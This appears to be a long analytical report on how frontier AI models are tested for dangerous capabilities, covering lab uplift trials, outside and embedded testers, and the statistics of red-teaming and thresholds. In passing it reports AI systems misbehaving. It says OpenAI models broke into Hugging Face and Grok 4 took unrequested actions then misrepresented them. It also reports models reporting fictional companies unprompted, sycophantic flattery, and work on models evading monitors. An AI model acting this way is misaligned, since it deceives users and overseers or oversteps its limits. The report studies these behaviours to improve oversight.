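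Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

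The chat records help explain why the benefit was so small. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Molecular cloning required exact DNA sequences and matching materials, which the models often got wrong. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users came to find the models less helpful over the eight weeks.

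### How the laboratory result compares with the developers' tests

The results of the laboratory trial conflict most clearly with those of the written tests. According to a METR (2026) article by a researcher who helped run the trial, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Someone who knew only that score would have expected novices with AI to do much better than they did, and most experts who forecast the result also expected them to do better.

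Unlike the laboratory trial, a trial of computer-based tasks found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks with or without AI. After statistical adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16 times" is a ratio of odds, while the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the 22.1% that virologists averaged in SecureBio's own study.

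Novices can therefore get expert-level answers from a model, but in the summer of 2025 they mostly couldn't use those answers to complete an experiment. This supports the worry that written tests of laboratory skill, including the four OpenAI uses, overstate how much a model helps a novice.

The laboratory trial's results are closer to those of Anthropic's trial. In both, the model sped up parts of the work but did not get people through to the end, and users carried its mistakes into later steps. The two studies differ in almost everything else, including the participants' training, the length of the task and the age of the models, so their agreement is weak evidence at best.

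These results are not much reassurance about the models of late 2026, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and developers have since released several generations. The trial might also have underestimated the older models. About 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment could have helped the model diagnose it, and a determined attacker might learn to use a model better than a volunteer would. The baseline is the more lasting result. Experts had disagreed about how many novices could do this work unaided, and future trials now have a figure to compare with.

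### What outside testers receive

Developers also give their models to outside organisations to test before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that this can confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. How well this works depends on which version testers get, how long they have it, and whether they can publish their findings.

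| Tester | What it tested | What it received | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Astra's biological abilities and refusals | A pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two with safeguards | Safeguard classifiers off for the ability tests |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks | The final version and one without refusals, with full written reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the publication |
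| Apollo Research | Astra's tendency to deceive and sabotage | A near-final version | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning |
| UK AI Security Institute | How well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning | Access that included its raw reasoning | Limited time, and no completed tests of the model acting as an agent |

SecureBio's work on Astra, summarised in OpenAI's system card for the model, shows what an outsider can add. Some of SecureBio's tests have no counterpart among OpenAI's own, such as asking a model to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. On that test, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of avoiding DNA manufacturers' screening, the helpful-only version produced the first answer that SecureBio had seen earn full credit. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the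 answer's efficiency and reliability, so nobody knows whether it would work in practice.

SecureBio also checked the safeguards. Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

SecureBio and OpenAI report different scores for Astra on the same virology test. SecureBio reports 57.8%, leaving out refused questions. OpenAI reports 55.78%, or 63.11% when refusals are counted as correct. Applying SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60%, so the scoring rule explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from a different version of the model, different prompts or chance. All of these figures are far above the 31% threshold, so the difference doesn't matter here.

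Outside testers can also find faults that matter apart from any test score. The UK institute noticed that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. This leaves little to work with for anyone who monitors the model by reading those summaries, as the institute did. The institute also estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it easier for the model to do something a monitor can't see, but the institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about it.

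In another of the institute's evaluations, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and checked whether they tried to sabotage safety research.

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The US government can influence a release before the model is announced. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities in advance, and at the government's request it began the release with a small group of trusted partners.

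Who controls publication affects how useful an outside test is to readers. METR (2026) opens its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A review is reasonable because METR had seen confidential information. But a right of approval goes further than a right to remove secrets, and readers can't tell whether a company has ever used it to stop a finding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. The delay protects users when the finding is a way around the safeguards. It is harder to justify when the finding is about what the model can do, because a fix would rarely change that.

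### Testing several developers at once

System cards are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests and scoring rules. An outside organisation can produce comparable results by running the same tests on every company's models.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has a monitoring platform that runs a common set of tests on released models from Chinese and Western developers. Because the models are already public, no developer has to grant access or approve the results. But the results come after release, and they may partly reflect how often a model refuses, since outsiders rarely get a helpful-only version.

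METR has had deeper access to fewer companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, which nobody could do from the public versions. It also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement is easy to include and helps readers judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

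### OpenAI's embedded assessments

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.
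- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

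These assessments mainly examine how models behave and whether the company would notice if they behaved badly. The assessments do little to check OpenAI's conclusions about biological weapons or cyberattacks. For those risks, readers of a system card still depend on short tests by organisations such as SecureBio.

The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,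 and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

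The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging of these restrictions. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research model. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Other terms make the assessments more credible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which at least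 lets readers know that something is missing.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Both judgements seem fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation whose main audience is the developer's own staff gives outsiders less reason to trust the developer.

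### What the time and money buy

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. That is between METR's figures for two written tests it might replace, about $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests. Developers can rerun a written test on every new model, but models now beat the experts on most written tests within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model in the same trial adds little to the total.

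Time is the bigger obstacle. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. A company typically plans to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing training. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quicker tests still support the conclusions developers draw from them.

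The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected. OpenAI and Anthropic can do that with models they run on their own computers. A company that lets people download a model can't take it back, so it has a much stronger reason to wait for the trial. The delay in getting results also matters less if a developer assumes the model is dangerous until they arrive, as OpenAI does with Astra in biology.

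Evidence of this kind changes informed opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

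A three-day outside test leaves enough time to run a prepared set of tests but little to investigate unexpected results. Developers could give testers weeks with an earlier version of the model, at the risk that the final version differs. Anthropic took that risk in its own trials, using an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. It then compared the two versions' scores on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous abilities were similar. Outside testers could use the same method, and the developer would have to do little more than start the process earlier.

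Trials are hardest to run for the most severe threats. To learn whether a model helps a team of experts design a new pathogen, researchers would have to recruit whole teams, define success for something nobody has done before, and supervise work that could be dangerous. The closest study in Anthropic's card had ten biologists and no control group, and it tested plans on paper.

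## Open-ended red-teaming compared with testing by category

All the tests described so far start from a danger that somebody has already named. In open-ended red-teaming, people or programs search a model for harmful behaviour and choose what to try, so they can find dangers that aren't on the developer's list.

### Three kinds of work with one name

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security specialists later used it for modelling an attacker. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. A 2023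 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times, but defined it as almost any structured effort to find flaws.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming by experts in one domain from open-ended red-teaming that explores new risks. In expert red-teaming, the developer chooses the danger beforehand, and the experts decide only how to probe it. The biologists who worked with Claude Mythos Preview and rated its help with weapons did this kind of red-teaming. Their findings inform the verdict on a listed category, so their work is part of category testing.

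Other testers try to break a model's refusals, which is usually called jailbreak testing. They know beforehand which answers the model should withhold, and they test how reliably it withholds them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, along with automated attackers that adjust to the model's replies. With the automated attackers, the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withstands every one. This standard is demanding because a model that withstands 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row.

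In open-ended red-teaming, testers start without knowing what kind of harm they might find. Developers often don't distinguish this from jailbreak testing. One sentence in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's red-teaming as both testing robustness against known harms and uncovering potential new risks. A system card that mentions "extensive red-teaming" may therefore mean that testers searched for unknown dangers, or only that they tried hard to get forbidden answers.

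### How the two methods differ

| | Category testing | Open-ended red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | The developer, before testing starts | The searchers, as they go |
| When the work stops | When the model has attempted every task | When time, money or ideas run out |
| What counts as a result | A score, usually compared with a threshold | An example of harmful behaviour that others can check |
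| Whether others can repeat it | Yes, with the same tasks and settings | They can often reproduce an example, but rarely the search |
| Whether it can compare models | Yes, if the settings match | Poorly, because each search takes its own path |
| What a null result means | Failures on tasks like these are probably rarer than a known limit | These searchers found nothing in the time they had |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several things that can change what a red team finds, including its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model has. Two teams could therefore report different dangers in the same model without either making a mistake. A model may also have fewer reported problems than its rival only because a less imaginative team tested it.

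The table's last row applies to tests in which each try could reveal a failure, such as a harmful answer or an act of deception. It doesn't apply to capability tests, which count successes.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers put n requests to a model and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

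If a model gets through 300 tries without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of getting through all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). With 3,000 clean tries the bound is 0.1%, and testers would need about 3 million to get it down to one in a million. Even a low bound can allow many failures once a model is widely used. If people made 100,000 requests of this kind in a month, a failure rate of 1% would mean 1,000 failures.

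Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in AI tests too. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, 300 tries with no detected failures put an upper bound of about 2% on the true failure rate.

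The tries also have to be independent and come from a defined population of requests. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each and the model always responds to each question the same way, they have only 30 independent tries, and the bound is 10%. If all the questions are in English, the bound doesn't cover requests in other languages.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no failures should change someone's mind, using 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. A benchmark of this size is therefore quite informative about common failures but nearly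 useless for rare ones.

Larger benchmarks help only up to a point. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 tries without a failure can't halve the odds that the higher rate is correct if that rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Nobody knows whether the failures that matter most for biological weapons are that rare. If they are, developers will need other evidence, because no practical number of prompts will show which rate is correct.

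Developers' reports of zero failures can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several and found that they counted different things. One counted repeated runs of a single task, another counted whole challenges with 30 attempts at each, and in a third, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. Putting any of these counts into the 3/n formula would give a bound on something the reader probably didn't have in mind. A reported "0%" with no count or rounding rule may not mean zero failures, since 2 failures in 500 would also round to 0%.

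A free search doesn't support such a bound. The searchers choose each try based on the last answer, so the tries aren't independent, and they aren't drawn from a defined population. For example, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models and saw none that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. Someone who applied the rule to the whole collection would conclude that the models produced harmful code less than 0.01% of the time, even though nobody had asked them for any.

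A search that finds nothing can still be informative if the developer knows how good the searchers are. Kaur gives the example of a red team that would find a problem in 90% of unsafe models and raise an alarm about 10% of safe ones. If this team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed test for a one-in-a-thousand failure would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. If the team would also raise an alarm about 90% of safe models, finding nothing would not change the odds.

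These rates are invented, and real red teams seldom know their own. A developer could estimate them by planting faults in some models and checking how often the team finds them. The estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so it would help least with dangers that nobody has imagined.

### What the early exercises showed

In the 2022 exercise, 324 crowdworkers in the United States had open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. They received a short list of example topics but could choose their own, and Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

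In earlier tests with a standard set of prompts, Anthropic had found that giving a model examples of good behaviour made it much less toxic. But the crowdworkers could make such a model misbehave about as easily as one without the examples. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the standard prompts might have been less adversarial than a person who keeps trying.

The exercise also had most of the weaknesses that critics later found in red-teaming. About 50 of the crowdworkers produced 80% of the attacks. Because crowdworkers were paid by the task, some saved time by reusing a template with a few words changed. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The researchers also didn't know whether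 the crowdworkers had the expertise to tell a correct answer about explosives from a wrong one.

Reviewers could also label each conversation with up to two of 20 topics, and they often chose "Other". Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that no fixed set of topics was likely to be complete. They suggested combining a list of known harms with open-ended search, which would also have helped address the lack of attacks on code.

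Two years later, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six public red-teaming exercises, including this one, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what its organisers should disclose. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Experts had more time, and in two cases the work lasted six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

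None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. This is only limited evidence against red-teaming, because the review drew its cases from news stories and public reports, and a company that cancelled a release after red-teaming might never announce it. In every case, red-teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The review is therefore a good argument against relying on red-teaming alone, and it recommended using red-teaming alongside other tests.

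Microsoft's red team reached a similar view from experience. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is titled "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Benchmarks measure known harms and make models easy to compare. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but it can reveal new kinds of harm, such as using a persuasive model to automate scams, and can take account of where people will use a product.

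Microsoft's team starts with the damage a product could do and works backwards to how it might happen. It uses software to generate and score many attempts, but found that AI graders were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Catastrophic risks lie in these areas, so experts still need to check what automated search finds.

### What free search has found since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Results from the company's fixed tests and from a trial with a small number of users had looked good. No test in its release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

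OpenAI's expert testers had also spent time simply talking to the model, and some of them felt its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and the company released the update because the other results were positive. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed. Free exploration produced a warning, though a vague one, which none of the fixed tests did.

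A commentary titled *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objected that OpenAI tests "for particular things, not for worrisome things in general". The criticism is fair, but the only remedy a developer can apply to every release is to test for more specific problems and keep searching for others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites GPT-4o as a case in which evaluations underestimated the worst a model can do. It calls for fast, exploratory testing for many possible risks before release.

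Automation has made such searches much less work. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses one AI model to investigate another. A researcher describes a situation or behaviour in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the users, simulates the tools and holds a long conversation with the model under test, adjusting its approach as it goes. A third model scores the transcript, and people read the most worrying ones.

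*ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a later auditing tool, describes Petri as a way to test hypotheses that researchers specify. Petri is therefore only partly open-ended, because a person chooses the starting point, though the auditor decides how to proceed from there. This still leaves room for surprises. In Anthropic's first trial, which covered 14 models and 111 starting instructions, several models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, without being asked. Anthropic had first described this behaviour a few months earlier, in the system card for Claude 4.

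Some models tried to report a company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than a consistent wish to prevent harm. A test that included only serious crimes would not have shown that models also report harmless acts, and a reader might have mistaken the reporting for good judgement.

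In a larger trial in January 2026, xAI's Grok 4 showed a different problem, an unusually high score for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the model often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. The researchers knew where to look because of the score, but they understood the pattern only after reading the conversations.

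None of these discoveries is a catastrophic risk by developers' or California's definitions. Free search has a good record of finding unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, but these cases don't show that it would find a new route to mass death. The closest recent example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test of a category already on the company's list.

### Where automated search falls short

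Petri's scores need more cautious interpretation than those of a fixed test. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran the same 181 starting instructions on every model, and three judges scored every transcript. This produced 1,086 scores per model, but from only 181 situations. The average also depends on how many of those situations give the model a reason to misbehave, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Doubling the number of situations that give a model a reason to deceive would tend to raise the deception scores, even if the models stayed the same. The scores are useful for comparing models tested on the same set, but a score of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance of deception in real use.

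The auditor has to invent the model's entire environment, and mistakes in it can reveal that it is a test. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions and added a check that makes it redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes made Claude models show awareness of being tested about 47% less often. But they also made opportunities to misbehave come later and among more routine material. Some models failed to notice these opportunities and got the same good score as models that noticed them and didn't misbehave.

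Researchers have since started audits from records of real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues public transcripts of ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic did something similar for Claude Mythos 5 with internal coding sessions. This makes the start of a test much more convincing, but it keeps the search close to what people already do with models.

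In tests for catastrophic misuse, *ANCHOR* found that existing auditor models either refused to play a malicious user or failed to get harmful work out of the model under test. Developers who relied on them would therefore underestimate the risk. *ANCHOR*'s remedy is an auditor that will play a malicious user. A developer would have to guard this auditor as carefully as a model without refusals.

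### From a discovery to a fixed test

To turn an example from open-ended red-teaming into a test, testers first have to find out how often the behaviour occurs, because models can respond differently to the same request. Microsoft's team suspected that an image generator was reproducing gender stereotypes. It wrote descriptions of people at work without stating their gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the results by hand. This gave the team a rate that could be measured again on the next version.

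The next step is to learn what causes the behaviour. When Anthropic studied the models that reported wrongdoing, it changed one feature of the situation at a time. Models reported less often if they had less freedom to act, if the company's leaders weren't involved or if the wrongdoing was less serious. Freedom to act generally made the largest difference. A test designer could write new situations that vary these features, which would be a much better test than repeating the original conversation word for word.

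The designer also needs a scoring rule that different people apply in the same way, which the 2022 exercise lacked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a more precise ten-point scale for harmful answers. A score of 1 is a clear refusal, 5 to 7 is meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 is concrete help that someone could act on.

Finally, the developer decides whether to use the new test as a regression test, which checks that an old problem hasn't come back, or as a test that can block a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would consider blocking launches over behaviour problems. A discovery leads to a new risk category only if it meets the developer's criteria for one. OpenAI, for example, requires severe harm, and sycophancy would probably not meet that requirement.

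Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on whether they commit to looking for unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red-teaming might reveal new risks, but no company described a process for finding them. All twelve also scored 10% or less on using red-teaming results to revise their threat models. The study assessed only the documents, so some companies may do more than they promise, but outsiders can't hold them to work they haven't committed to.

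A test built from a model's past failures is biased towards showing improvement. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. It will fail on about 100 of them, and those 100 become the new test. If the developer runs the same model on this test, it will fail only about 10 times, and its failure rate will seem to have fallen by 90%. Testers can avoid this bias by rerunning the old model alongside the new one, or by writing new prompts about the same behaviour.

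Comparing generations of models raises a related difficulty. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, then used those prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak test. The earlier models naturally did worse on them, as OpenAI acknowledges. To check that Astra could resist more than familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

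Open-ended red-teaming is also a good way to test whether a fix worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents tried to correct known faults in models, and benchmarks measured their progress. For each fault, Petri also ran an audit in which the auditor had to invent a new situation. If a model improves on the benchmark but still misbehaves in the new situations, it has probably just learned to pass the benchmark. The same Claude model acted as both auditor and judge, so any blind spot in that model could have affected both the search and the scoring.

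### What each method is for

The best argument for category testing is that it gives companies something definite to make promises about. A company can commit in advance to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and outsiders can later check whether it kept its word. It can't make the same kind of promise about whatever a red team happens to find. Category testing also makes developers examine dangers that open-ended red-teamers tend to neglect because testing for them is slow, technical or dull. For example, someone with an hour to make a model misbehave will probably try to get it to produce insults rather than test whether it can troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure.

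Category testing can also measure how much a model adds to people's abilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely include a comparison with what people could do using ordinary tools. A red team that stops at a shocking answer won't learn whether the answer adds anything to what a web search would provide. Uplift trials are designed to test this.

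The argument for open-ended red-teaming is that a list contains only the dangers somebody has thought of, and better scores on its tests can't reveal any others. *Petri*, the post that introduced Anthropic's tool, makes this point about misaligned behaviour, which can take so many forms that testing only a handful will probably miss much of what matters. A single reproducible discovery can also overturn a safety claim, however many clean results support it.

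The results of open-ended red-teaming also depend on who does it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports the criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's own classification of harms over the harms users would describe. A company's staff may therefore miss the same things in an open-ended search that they missed when they wrote the list. Outsiders with different backgrounds help, and some should have the expertise to recognise a dangerous answer in biology or cybersecurity.

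A developer should use category tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and open-ended red-teaming to find what the list and the tests have missed. If red-teaming finds nothing, that should never offset a worrying score in a category. When time is short, developers usually cut open-ended red-teaming first, because no threshold depends on it. They would often do better to drop a saturated test and have the same staff spend those days on red-teaming.

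## Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

At the end of testing, a developer usually has mixed results. Some scores are above their indicative thresholds and others below, the experts disagree, and outside testers may have had only a few days with the model. The developer still has to reach one verdict in each risk category, because the safeguards depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reach that verdict by judgement, without a formula.

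### Three possible verdicts

A developer can conclude that a model has crossed a capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence can't rule it out.

One good demonstration can be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that breaks into well-protected software without help has shown that it can do so, even if it scores low on other cyber tests.

Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold is harder than showing that it has, because a low score can have causes other than a lack of ability. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the Critical level in biology because the model missed the indicative threshold on all four tests of novel design. However, a model can also reach that level by making a known, regulated agent from start to finish without human help, and tests of novel design provide little evidence about that ability.

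Sometimes a developer can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 has crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. Both companies apply the safeguards anyway.

They do so because one of the two possible mistakes would do far more harm than the other. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much damage as a set of unnecessary safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having if the chance of the catastrophe without them is above 1 in 1,000. A developer that waited for proof would demand far more certainty than that. Gathering proof also takes weeks, and the company's own staff may be using the model in the meantime.

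Unnecessary safeguards do hinder legitimate work. Security teams build trial attacks to find out whether a flaw in their software is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for such attacks with the settings for approved defenders but 2.4% with its standard safeguards, so anyone without approval loses most of that help.

A developer can also rely too much on "cannot rule out" verdicts. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place. This saves effort, but a developer could then give the same verdict to a model that barely reaches the threshold and one far beyond it. Protections designed for the weaker model may not be enough for the stronger one.

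### Combining several scores

Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds for High in biology after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI hasn't said whether two would have been enough.

The choice of rule matters a lot when a model is near the thresholds. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of exceeding each of four thresholds, and the results are independent. A rule that requires only one high score would trigger an alarm 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), compared with 31% for a rule that requires at least three and 6% for a rule that requires all four. A company that chose its rule after seeing the scores could usually get the verdict it wanted.

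The right rule for combining test results depends on how the tests relate to the danger. If each test covers a different route to catastrophe, one high score is enough to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, because an attacker needs only one route. If each covers a step that no attacker can skip, one trustworthy low score is reassuring. OpenAI's four biology tests are instead overlapping measurements of the same bottleneck, laboratory skill, so it makes sense to weigh them together and give the least weight to the weakest test.

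Evidence closer to the real danger should also count for more, so a good laboratory trial should outweigh the written tests if the two conflict.

### How certain is one score?

ProtocolQA was the only laboratory test on which Astra scored below the threshold even after the adjustment for refusals. Its adjusted score was 45.37%, or 49 of 108 questions. Reaching the 54% threshold would have required 59.

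The 108 questions are a sample of all the questions that OpenAI could have asked about failed procedures. With a different sample, the score would have been somewhat different. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4537 × 0.5463 / 108) ≈ 0.048

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9.4 percentage points, to each side of the score. It runs from about 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold that Astra missed.

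Still, the result is evidence that Astra's true success rate is below the threshold, since a model with a true rate of exactly 54% would score this low only about 4% of the time. A one-sided limit arguably suits the question better, because the developer only needs to know whether the true rate could be as high as 54%. The 95% upper limit is about 53%. The result is so close that whether the range includes the threshold depends on which of the two standard methods is used.

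The calculation may also wrongly assume one attempt per question. Astra's unadjusted score of 41.36% matches 134 out of 324 but no whole number out of 108, so OpenAI may have averaged three attempts at each question. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck in the model's answers but not of luck in the choice of questions. The interval would narrow to roughly 40% to 51% if all the luck were in the answers, and would stay at 36% to 55% if the model gave the same answer every time. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from only 19 scientists.

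OpenAI treats Astra as High anyway, so none of this changes its classification, but it would matter for a model whose other scores were also close to the threshold. A sensible rule would be to call a score "below the threshold" only if its whole interval is below the threshold, and otherwise to say that the test can't rule the ability out.

Adding questions to a test reduces the sampling error in a model's score, but not the uncertainty about where the threshold should be. On the gene-therapy test for the Critical level, Astra had to predict results for 1,100 virus variants and scored 0.528. If the variants are roughly independent, the 95% interval around that score is about 0.48 to 0.57, which is below the 0.600 threshold. The main weakness of this comparison is the threshold itself, which rests on expert opinion.

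### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

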